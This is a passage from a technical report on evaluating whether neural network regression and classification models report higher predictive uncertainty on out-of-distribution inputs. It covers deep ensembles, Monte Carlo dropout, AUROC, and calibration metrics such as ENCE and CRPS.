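# Testing whether a neural network's predictive uncertainty rises on out-of-distribution inputs

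## What the test measures and how it is run

A regression model predicts a number from other numbers, such as the price of a house from its size and location, or the energy of a molecule from the positions of its atoms. Many such models are neural networks, and many of their users need an error bar with each prediction to decide whether to act on it or measure again. The error bar matters most when the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training inputs. A network can be badly wrong on such inputs, so a useful error bar would be wider for them.

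The out-of-distribution (OOD) test checks whether a neural network's predictive uncertainty rises on inputs unlike its training data. A researcher gives a trained model a set of ordinary inputs and a set of shifted ones, then compares the uncertainty it reports on each. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) proposed this test, along with calibration, as a way to judge uncertainty estimates, since the correct uncertainty for a given input is usually unknown.

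### A network that outputs a mean and a variance

An ordinary regression network has a single output with no error bar, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between that output and the true value. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, following earlier work, gave the final layer two outputs, the mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) of a Gaussian distribution for the outcome at input x. Variance must be positive, so they passed the second output, z, through log(1 + eᶻ) and added a tiny constant.

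The training data contain outcomes but no variances, so the network has to learn the variance indirectly, through the log-likelihood. This is the logarithm of the probability density that the predicted distribution assigns to the outcome that actually occurred. Training minimises its negative:

−log p(y|x) = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant

The logarithm on the right penalises a needlessly wide distribution, and the fraction penalises an error that is large for the stated variance. If the prediction misses by 2, the penalty, leaving out the constant, is 2.00 for a standard deviation of 1, 2.32 for a standard deviation of 10, and 1.19 for a standard deviation of 2, which matches the error. Over many similar inputs, the best variance is the average squared error. Log-likelihood is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that on average no forecast scores better than the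 true distribution.

The variance output learns the size of the network's errors on its training inputs. Far from those inputs it has no errors to learn from, so its value there is an extrapolation and can be too small. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained networks of this type on molecular energies and found that late in training the predicted variance fell one to two orders of magnitude below the squared error on shifted test data. They think the variance output probably shrank along with the errors on the training molecules, and so was also small for molecules where the errors had not shrunk.

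### Several predictions for one input

Most methods therefore add a further source of information, which is how much the prediction changes between several plausible models.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that share one design and one training set but start from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used five networks and shuffled the order of the data for each. They trained every network on the full dataset instead of giving each its own random resample, a common practice with other ensembles, because a resample holds only about 63% of the distinct data points and made the results worse. The networks' disagreement therefore comes only from the randomness of training. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) compared this disagreement with the disagreement that different training data would have caused, and found that training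 randomness contributed more in classification tasks.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on at prediction time. They ran the same input through the network many times, each time with different units off, and took the average as the prediction. Their predictive variance is the variance between these runs plus a noise term, the inverse of the "model precision". The noise term is the same for every input, so any rise in predictive variance on shifted inputs must come from the variation between runs.

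A Bayesian neural network replaces the single value of each weight with a probability distribution. Training uses the data to update a prior distribution to a posterior. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior gives a complete network with its own prediction. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for deep networks, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes the usual substitutes. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, which is fast but introduces a bias. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the true posterior, but it requires too much computation for large problems.

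In this report, "ensemble spread" means the standard deviation of the predictions at a single input, whichever method produces them. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) stresses that the input stays fixed while the network varies. Differences between predictions for different inputs do not measure uncertainty.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The two ingredients correspond roughly to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. More data could remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering. The distinction depends partly on the model one has in mind. Haußmann and colleagues give the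 example of a die roll, which is random in any ordinary description, though a model with enough microscopic detail could predict it.

For an ensemble of M networks, treated as an equal mixture of their M Gaussians, the variance at an input x splits exactly:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

Here μ̄(x) is the average of the M means. By the law of total variance, the total variance equals the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means. This follows from writing the variance of the mixture as the average of σₘ² + μₘ², minus μ̄², and collecting the terms in μ. The average predicted variance is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The square root of the total is the predictive standard deviation.

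For example, five networks might each predict a variance of 0.25, with means of 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 on an ordinary input and 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 on a shifted input.

| | Ordinary input | Shifted input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Variance of the means | 0.02 | 18 | 900 |
| Total variance | 0.27 | 18.25 | 68 |
| Ensemble spread | 0.14 | 4.24 | 30 |
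| Predictive standard deviation | 0.52 | 4.27 | 8 |

For the same five networks and the same two inputs, the predictive standard deviation rises 8-fold and the ensemble spread rises 30-fold. Reporting a variance instead of a standard deviation makes the ratio larger still. The gap between the two measures widens when outcomes are noisier. If each network had predicted a variance of 100 instead of 0.25, the spread would still have risen 30-fold, but the predictive standard deviation would have risen only 9%, from 10.0 to 10.9. A report of an OOD test therefore has to name the quantity it uses for readers to be able to interpret the result.

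The choice of quantity affects real results too. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles to read a four-digit number from a mosaic of four handwritten digits, then showed them images from other sources. They scored each quantity by AUROC, a measure explained below on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The average predicted variance scored 0.714, the total variance 0.777 and the variance of the means 0.820. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the gap was smaller and in the other direction. A deep ensemble scored 0.663 with the predictive standard deviation and 0.658 with mutual information, another measure of disagreement between models. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensembles of networks that take graphs as input had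 almost no spread between models, while their average predicted variance stayed fairly large.

The names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are also imprecise. Tolloso and colleagues worked with computed molecular energies, which are deterministic, so strictly there was no aleatoric uncertainty. Their networks still predicted a positive variance, because the variance output accounts for whatever error remains in the predicted mean. The researchers treat the names as working labels for the two parts of the formula.

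### Why the rise needs a test

Neither ensembles nor dropout guarantees that networks will disagree where they have no data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that neither method explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. Whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs has to be tested. A Gaussian process, an older statistical model, does make this comparison. Its variance formula measures the similarity between the new input and every training input using a function called a kernel, which the modeller chooses.

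*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a case where an ensemble fails. The ensemble was trained on a function that depends only on the distance from the origin, then tested at distances outside the training range. Its members were ReLU networks, whose outputs are piecewise linear, so they all extrapolated along straight lines in the same direction. Their predictions therefore agreed even though all of them were wrong by a wide margin.

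Some researchers have defined the desired behaviour formally. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) calls a model "input distance aware" if some summary of its predicted distribution, such as the variance, reflects the distance between the input and the training data. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, use a stricter version, in which uncertainty must never fall as the input moves away from the nearest training point. They write that deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout do not reliably have this property far from the data. The OOD test is an easier but coarser check of the same idea, because it compares two sets of inputs and does not measure how uncertainty changes between them.

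### The steps

The researcher first trains the model as usual, keeping some ordinary inputs out of training to use as a baseline. The training inputs would make a poor baseline because a model can be more confident on them than on new inputs of the same kind. The test could then show a rise in uncertainty that the shift in distribution did not cause.

The next step is to choose the shift, which is where practice varies most. One method is to alter the ordinary inputs. *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) used ten public regression datasets and added random noise, centred on four standard deviations of the data, to each data point. Another method is to hold back real data. Tolloso and colleagues kept 40% of their molecular systems out of training and tested on those. In another experiment, they trained on the lower-energy half of each system's configurations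 and tested on the higher-energy ones.

The researcher then computes the same uncertainty score for every input in both sets and compares the scores of the two sets. In the neural activation coverage experiments, the score was the standard deviation of the predictions from ten networks or from ten dropout passes.

The procedure never uses the true outcome for a shifted input, since the mean, variance and spread can all be computed from the input alone. This is a large practical advantage because the true outcome for an altered input often does not exist. For example, if a researcher multiplies a house's floor area by ten, there is no recorded sale price for the altered house. Without true outcomes, the test can show that uncertainty rose, but not whether it rose by the right amount. Whether uncertainty should rise on every unfamiliar input is a separate question, addressed later through a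 comparison with measured regret.

### Ways to compare the two sets

The simplest comparison divides the mean predictive standard deviation on shifted inputs by the mean on ordinary ones. This ratio is easy to read and shows the size of the effect, but a few extreme inputs can make it large. If 99 of 100 shifted inputs keep the ordinary standard deviation of 1 and the last one jumps to 701, the mean rises 8-fold even though uncertainty rose on only one input. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026), on a model of plasma behaviour in fusion devices, uses a variant that avoids this problem by scoring each input separately. It divides the spread at that input by the average spread on the validation set, a held-out sample of ordinary data.

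A histogram of the scores for each set would immediately reveal the extreme input. Histograms also show the overlap, the tails and the size of the gap. But readers have to judge them by eye, which becomes unworkable with ten datasets and five methods.

Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* because it does not require choosing a threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Suppose three ordinary inputs score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and three OOD inputs score 0.7, 0.8 and 1.5. The OOD input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A value below 0.5 would mean that uncertainty tends to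 be lower on OOD inputs than on ordinary ones.

Changing the 1.5 to 150 leaves the AUROC at 0.78, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An ensemble whose standard deviation is 0.52 on every ordinary input and 0.53 on every shifted one therefore gets a perfect 1, as does one that goes from 0.52 to 4.27. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, drew histograms for imaginary detectors with the same AUROC and very different gaps between the two sets. They argued that a narrow gap makes a detector fragile, because a slightly misplaced threshold badly degrades its performance. In their tests on real image classifiers, one detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on photographs of house numbers but missed 51% of them when the threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images.

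When the shift varies in degree, a researcher can test whether uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always increase together and 0 if there is no such tendency. The fusion study found a correlation of 0.73 between ensemble spread and distance from the centre of the training data, with distance scaled by how widely the data vary in each direction. The result depends on the choice of distance, since an input in an empty region between two clusters of data may be close to the centre but far from every training point. Like AUROC, this correlation ignores the size of the uncertainty.

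A network's uncertainty can rank its errors well under distribution shift and still misstate their size. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared the width of a deep ensemble's intervals with the actual error on shifted inputs. Under a hard shift, the median rank correlation across datasets was 0.65, so the intervals were mostly wider where the errors were larger, but they were still too narrow. Tolloso and colleagues found that their ensembles ranked errors better on higher-energy configurations than on ordinary ones, but the mismatch between predicted variance and squared error grew about fourfold, or sevenfold for networks first trained on less accurate data.

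### Log-likelihood and calibration as alternatives

When the true outcomes are known, one can score the predicted distributions directly with the log-likelihood used in training, averaged over inputs the network has not seen. Unlike AUROC, the log-likelihood is sensitive to the size of the uncertainty. But it rewards both an accurate mean and a suitable variance, and one cannot tell from the score alone which of them improved. In the study of graph networks, ensembles had a somewhat better log-likelihood than single networks, and nearly all of the gain came from more accurate predictions. An average over ordinary test data also gives no information about shifted inputs.

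A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many cases. For example, about 95% of its 95% intervals should contain the true value. Checking calibration requires observed outcomes, whereas the OOD test compares the model's uncertainty on OOD inputs with its uncertainty on in-distribution inputs.

Haußmann and colleagues show how much the location of the test points matters for such a check. They fitted a curve with four methods, including a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and an ensemble trained to keep its members different from one another. All four gave intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should when the test points lay inside the training range, but none did when the test set included points beyond it.

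## The 2017 deep ensembles experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues judged predictive uncertainty by its calibration and by whether it rises on out-of-distribution inputs. A model can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, a model could predict the average price for every house, with the overall spread of prices as its standard deviation. It would be roughly calibrated on ordinary houses, but its standard deviation would be no larger for a castle.

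### The method

The experiments used the ensemble described in the previous section, an equally weighted mixture of five networks, each trained to minimize the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. To compute prediction intervals, the researchers replaced the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" recommends an ensemble of five networks as a default. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classification error was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the improvement came from the first five.

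They also tried adversarial training, an optional step meant to make the predictions smoother. For each training input x, the procedure constructs a nearby input on which the network is likely to do worse:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The gradient ∇ₓ loss shows whether raising or lowering each input variable would increase the loss. The formula uses only the gradient's sign, so every variable moves by the same fraction of its range, 1% by default. The network then trains on both x and x′ with the same outcome y. This adversarial training improved results on handwritten digits at every ensemble size and helped slightly on photographs of house numbers with a single network. It made no significant difference on tabular regression data.

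### The cubic curve

The regression test came from Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They drew 20 inputs at random between −4 and 4 and set y = x³ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They fitted a network with one layer of 100 hidden units and plotted its mean prediction with a band of three standard deviations on either side. As a reference, they also plotted the result from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using 30,000 posterior samples.

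Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reused the data and the network design, and compared plots of four variants by eye. The first was an ensemble of five networks trained on squared error, with an uncertainty band based only on the ensemble spread. The second was a single network trained on the negative log-likelihood, with a band based only on its variance output. The third added adversarial training to the single network, and the fourth was an ensemble of five networks with learned variances. The horizontal axis ran from about −6 to 6, so roughly a third of each plot covered inputs outside the training range.

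The noise has the same standard deviation at every input, so a correct band should widen beyond the data only because the shape of the curve is unknown there. The full ensemble's band did widen, and the researchers concluded that combining networks helped most far from the training points. They also concluded that a learned variance measured uncertainty better than the spread of networks trained on squared error.

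The true cubic rises from 64 at x = 4 to 216 at x = 6. Suppose a network matched the cubic's slope of 48 at x = 4 and continued in a straight line, as networks with piecewise linear outputs tend to do. It would predict 160 at x = 6, which is 56 too low. By this rough estimate, a band of three standard deviations would reach the true curve only if the predictive standard deviation at x = 6 were about 19, more than six times the standard deviation of the noise.

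But that figure is only right because the researchers decided the curve should stay cubic. The same 20 points are equally compatible with a curve that flattens out at x = 4, which would need a different band. The plot can therefore show that uncertainty rises beyond the data, but not that it rises by the right amount. The 2017 plots also left out the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result, which the 2015 plots at least included for comparison. The 2017 comparison gave no numerical score, used a single small dataset and did not include Monte Carlo dropout. It also had only one input variable, so inputs could leave the training data in only two directions.

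Researchers still use the cubic. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a method that gets an uncertainty score from one pass through one network. The network splits its output into a magnitude and a direction. The direction should have length 1, and the method treats any deviation from 1 as a sign of uncertainty. They trained on y = x³ between −4 and 4 but changed the noise, whose standard deviation rose from 0 at x = −2 to 20 at x = 2 and was zero elsewhere. The estimated standard deviation closely matched the true one. Outside the training range they had no true standard deviation to compare against, and the evidence was again that the bands visibly widened.

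### Real regression data without a shift

The 2017 paper also tested regression on ten real datasets, including house prices, concrete strength and building energy efficiency. This benchmark came from Hernández-Lobato and Adams too. They split each dataset at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and repeated this 20 times for most datasets. A random split gives test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the benchmark contains no OOD inputs.

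The ensemble had a better (lower) negative log-likelihood than Monte Carlo dropout on several datasets and a similar one on the rest. On the energy data, it scored 1.38 against dropout's 1.99, even though its typical prediction error was larger, at 2.09 against 1.66. The better score therefore came from its predicted uncertainty rather than from more accurate means.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues checked calibration separately on a dataset for predicting a song's release year. The deep ensemble was well calibrated. They also tested five networks trained on squared error, using only the spread of the networks' predictions as the error bar. The 80% intervals from that spread contained just 20% of the true values. If the errors were Gaussian, the ensemble's standard deviation was about a fifth of what it should have been. The networks' predictions of the average year for songs of a certain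 kind can be close together even when individual songs vary widely around that average, and the ensemble spread leaves out that variation.

These results suggest that the method is well calibrated on ordinary data. The cubic curve is the paper's only evidence that regression uncertainty rises on OOD inputs. A later section covers splits of the same datasets that leave a gap in the training data.

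### Classification tests on unseen categories

The paper's larger OOD tests used image classifiers. A classifier outputs a probability for each category, so the researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities instead of by a standard deviation:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of category k, averaged over the networks. Entropy is 0 when one category has all the probability. With ten categories, its maximum is 2.30, reached when all ten are equally likely.

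Averaging the networks' predictions raises the entropy when the networks disagree, so an ensemble's uncertainty can be high even when each network's is low. Suppose five networks each give a probability of 1 to a different digit. Each network's entropy is 0, but the average gives 0.2 to each of the five digits and has an entropy of 1.61.

For the main test, the researchers trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, then tested them on new MNIST digits and on NotMNIST, which contains images of letters in the same format. The networks can only answer with a digit, so every answer for a letter is wrong, and ideally they would give all ten digits similar probabilities. The researchers plotted histograms of predictive entropy for ensembles of 1, 5 and 10 networks and for 1, 5 and 10 dropout passes.

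Both methods had low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensemble's histogram moved towards higher entropy as the number of networks grew, much faster than the Monte Carlo dropout histogram did. Dropout's histogram for letters still had a peak near zero, so it classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The results were similar for networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, and tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs.

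Both of these shifts are large. A test on ImageNet was more like a mistake that could happen in practice. The researchers trained networks only on photographs of dogs, then showed them photographs from other categories. The uncertainty estimates for the unseen categories again improved as the ensemble grew.

The networks' predictions agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Low entropy on this image counts as a failure in the histograms because the image comes from NotMNIST, even though it could pass for one of the training digits. Inputs count as OOD here because of the dataset they came from, so some may not look unusual at all.

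The histograms do not show how much the low-entropy mistakes would matter to a user, so the researchers mixed MNIST digits with NotMNIST letters and plotted accuracy against confidence. The confidence of a prediction is the probability of the most likely category. For each threshold between 0 and 0.9, they calculated the share of correct predictions among those with at least that much confidence. They counted every prediction for a letter as incorrect.

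For example, suppose 1,000 digits are mixed with 1,000 letters, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps 950 digits, all classified correctly. Accuracy is 95% if the threshold also keeps 50 letters, but about 70% if it keeps 400. In the experiment, Monte Carlo dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, while the ensembles did much better. Unlike AUROC, these curves depend on the confidence values and not only on their order. They also depend on how many letters are in the mixture, so the accuracy figures apply only to that mixture.

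### Whether a single larger network would do as well

Deep ensembles became a standard method, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still calls them the gold standard. It also places some methods that need less computation in the top tier for OOD detection, including single-network methods that measure how far an input is from the training data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared deep ensembles with a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble, which approximates an ensemble with less computation. All four used the same network design and were trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy, the best calibration and the clearest separation between ordinary and OOD images.

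An ensemble is usually more accurate than one of its members, and a more accurate model may also have better uncertainty estimates. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network of similar accuracy can replicate an ensemble's benefits for uncertainty and robustness.

The researchers started from the idea that networks disagree more on out-of-distribution (OOD) images because no training data constrain them there. For a classifier, total uncertainty is the sum of the disagreement between networks and their average individual uncertainty, much as variance splits in regression. The researchers tested 13 ensembles of image classifiers and found that disagreement was higher on OOD images. They then compared OOD and ordinary images with the same average individual uncertainty. If disagreement carried extra information about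 unfamiliar images, it should still have been higher on the OOD ones, but in most cases the difference was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement was higher overall largely because the OOD datasets contained more images on which the individual networks were already uncertain.

A Gaussian process gave the opposite result under the same control. Abe and colleagues fitted one to 25 points on a line between 0 and 5, then examined its predictions between −5 and 0. Its epistemic variance was much higher there than in the training range, even among inputs with the same noise variance. So the control does not automatically remove the effect it is used to test for.

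They also compared an ensemble of four networks with a single network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with correlations of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. Across many other networks, ensembles and single networks with similar scores on ordinary images also tended to have similar accuracy, log-likelihood and Brier scores on shifted images.

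These experiments did not measure how well uncertainty separates OOD images from ordinary ones, using a metric such as AUROC. The shifted images also showed the same categories as the training images, unlike the letters in the 2017 test. The results therefore do not establish that a larger network detects unseen categories as well as an ensemble does. Abe and colleagues also grant that ensembling is a simple and reliable way to improve a network, and that training a single network to match an ensemble can be hard.

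Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well deep ensembles detect OOD inputs. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet categories and tested them on nine OOD datasets, including photographs of plants and animals, textures and medical images. They compared entropy with mutual information, which measures only disagreement among the networks, and with energy, a score computed from the networks' raw outputs before conversion to probabilities.

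| Uncertainty score | Single network, mean AUROC | Five networks, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.860 | 0.882 |
| Energy | 0.886 | 0.902 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.835 |

The ensemble detected OOD images better than its members did with both entropy and energy, but disagreement alone worked less well than a single network's entropy. Xia and Bouganis explain that networks cannot disagree strongly when each one spreads its probability over many categories, as happened on most of the OOD images. They think the ensemble does better because its members make different detection mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them.

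This partly answers the objection by showing that ensembling improves detection. But the ensemble was also more accurate, with an error of 16.3% against 19.0% for its members, so the comparison does not show whether a single network of equal accuracy would have done as well. The choice of score mattered about as much as the number of networks. One network with the energy score slightly outperformed five networks with entropy.

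It is unclear how far the objection applies to regression. In classification, the same probabilities determine both each network's uncertainty and the disagreement between networks. Regression networks output the mean and variance separately, so their means can spread apart while their predicted variances stay the same.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, made a related argument for regression. They studied random feature models, which resemble neural networks with only the last layer trained. They proved that when each model has more features than there are training points, the average of infinitely many models equals a single infinitely wide model. The ensemble variance at an input is then the expected squared difference between one model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. It measures how much the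 prediction would change with a larger model, which in general is not the same as uncertainty from a lack of data.

The result depends on how the random features are distributed. If they are Gaussian, as many earlier analyses assumed, the ensemble variance is proportional to the variance of a Gaussian process, which measures distance from the data. Dern and colleagues dropped this assumption because it describes common network features poorly. Under their theorem, ensemble spread can still rise on OOD inputs, but such a rise is not enough to show that the spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

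## A simulation in which a calibration score prefers the worse method

A model can do well on a calibration check, which usually uses inputs like the training inputs, and still have its narrowest error bars where it has the least data. In a simulation by Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021, *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*), Monte Carlo dropout came closer to the correct coverage than the bootstrap did. But its error bars for the underlying curve narrowed where data were scarce, while the bootstrap's widened.

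### What calibration checks measure

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) imagined that nature picks a probability distribution for each outcome and then draws the outcome from it. The ideal forecaster always states that distribution. In regression, this is the true distribution of the outcome at a given input, so the ideal forecaster is uncertain wherever the outcome is random.

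*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) also uses the phrase "ideal forecaster", but for a forecaster who is calibrated and predicts outcomes with 100% confidence. No one forecasting a fair coin could meet that definition, but a forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.5 is ideal in the 2007 sense. The rest of this section uses the 2007 meaning.

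Nobody can observe the true distribution at an input, only outcomes drawn from it. Calibration checks therefore test whether forecasts have the properties that ideal forecasts would have over many cases. The most detailed check uses the probability integral transform, which is the probability the forecast assigned to values at or below the observed outcome. If the forecast is a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the outcome is 12, the transform is 0.84. For an ideal forecaster with continuous forecasts, these values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A U-shaped histogram often means the forecasts are too narrow, since too many outcomes land in their tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide on average, and a slope means they are biased.

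Coverage, the fraction of outcomes inside the model's prediction intervals, contains less information than the histogram but is easier to read. If the histogram has 20 bars, the coverage of the central 90% intervals is the total area of the middle 18.

Kuleshov and colleagues condensed the comparison into one number. They chose several probability levels pⱼ and counted the fraction p̂ⱼ of outcomes that fell below the model's quantile for each level:

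calibration error = Σ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

The weights wⱼ were all 1 in their experiments. If 20%, 50% and 80% of outcomes fall below a model's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, the error is 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. They also proposed recalibration, which uses a separate sample of known outcomes to relabel the quantiles. If only 80 of 100 outcomes in that sample fall below the stated 95% quantile, recalibration relabels it as the 80% quantile.

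None of these checks measures how informative a forecast is. Gneiting and colleagues therefore added sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, and recommended the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts. Kuleshov and colleagues measure it by the average predicted variance, with lower variance meaning sharper forecasts.

### Forecasters who pass without being ideal

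Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated the need for sharpness with a simulation of 10,000 cases. In each case they drew a number μ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. The number μ stands for everything a forecaster could know, such as the current state of the atmosphere. They compared four forecasters:

- The ideal forecaster states a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1.
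- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states the overall distribution of outcomes, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster mixes the correct distribution in equal parts with a copy of it moved up or down by 1 at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the researcher who devised a similar example, chooses at random between a mean that is 0.5 too high, a mean that is 0.5 too low, and a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

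| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

All four forecasters had nearly flat histograms and nearly correct coverage. Hamill's forecaster never gives the right distribution, but its errors cancel over many cases. The interval widths and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) do distinguish the four. The CRPS takes the squared difference between the forecast probability that the outcome will be below a threshold and the result, which is 1 if the outcome was below it and 0 if not, and integrates this over all thresholds. Like the log-likelihood, it is a proper scoring rule.

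The house-price model from the previous section, which gives every house the same forecast, is a climatological forecaster. Kuleshov and colleagues also note that such a forecast is calibrated even though it ignores the inputs. The model's AUROC on an OOD test would be 0.5, counting each tie as half.

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) considers a model whose forecast is correct on average over every group of inputs that the model cannot tell apart. The paper proves that the predicted variance for such a group equals the average true variance within it plus the variance of its true means. The climatological forecaster treats all inputs as one group, so its variance of 2 consists of 1 from noise and 1 from differences in μ. The part from μ is epistemic, since a better model could remove it, but the forecaster is still calibrated. *Epistemic Uncertainty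 Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) likewise states that calibration metrics capture only part of epistemic uncertainty, because they ignore differences between cases in the same bin. Some newer calibration tests, covered later with measured regret, target epistemic uncertainty itself.

### Random standard deviations that become calibrated

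The climatological forecaster at least states a sensible standard deviation. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, showed that a model can pass a calibration test even with meaningless ones. They drew inputs x between 0.1 and 1 and gave each outcome a mean of x and a standard deviation of x. They trained a network to predict the outcome, but drew the predicted standard deviation for each input at random between 1 and 10. After they relabelled the quantiles by Kuleshov and colleagues' method, using 6,000 separate samples, the model was almost perfectly calibrated, even though its standard deviations still had no relation to the true ones.

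The relabelling works because it only has to make the frequencies right over the whole dataset. Levi and colleagues also gave an example that needs no relabelling. Suppose the outcome y is a standard Gaussian. The forecast is a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, centred on 0 with width |z|, where z is another standard Gaussian independent of y. The ratio y/|z| follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the probability integral transform is exactly uniform. The forecast therefore passes every check based on that transform, even though its width is random. This shows a problem in the definition of calibration as well as in the repair.

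They proposed a stricter definition, under which the squared error must match the predicted variance separately at each level of predicted variance:

E[(μ(x) − y)² | σ²(x) = σ²] = σ² for every σ²

To test this, they sort the test cases by predicted standard deviation and divide them into bins. In each bin they compare the root mean squared error with the square root of the average predicted variance. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is the average relative gap between the two. The random standard deviations clearly fail this check.

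A model that predicts the same standard deviation for every input can still get an ENCE of 0 if that value matches its typical error. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how much the predicted standard deviations vary, using the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean.

The choice between such metrics can change how a model is judged. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets and found that the metrics often gave conflicting assessments of the same recalibration result. The researchers considered ENCE and a criterion that combines coverage with interval width the most dependable. But even a dependable metric can't show whether uncertainty rises on OOD inputs if it is computed only on ordinary test data.

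### Dropout against the bootstrap

Sluijterman and colleagues looked at the case most relevant to OOD inputs, in which the model has little data in one region. They distinguish prediction intervals from confidence intervals. A prediction interval should contain a new outcome, so its width reflects both the noise and the uncertainty about the curve (epistemic uncertainty). A confidence interval should contain the true value of the curve, f(x), so its width reflects only the epistemic uncertainty. In their experiments, this width comes from the ensemble spread.

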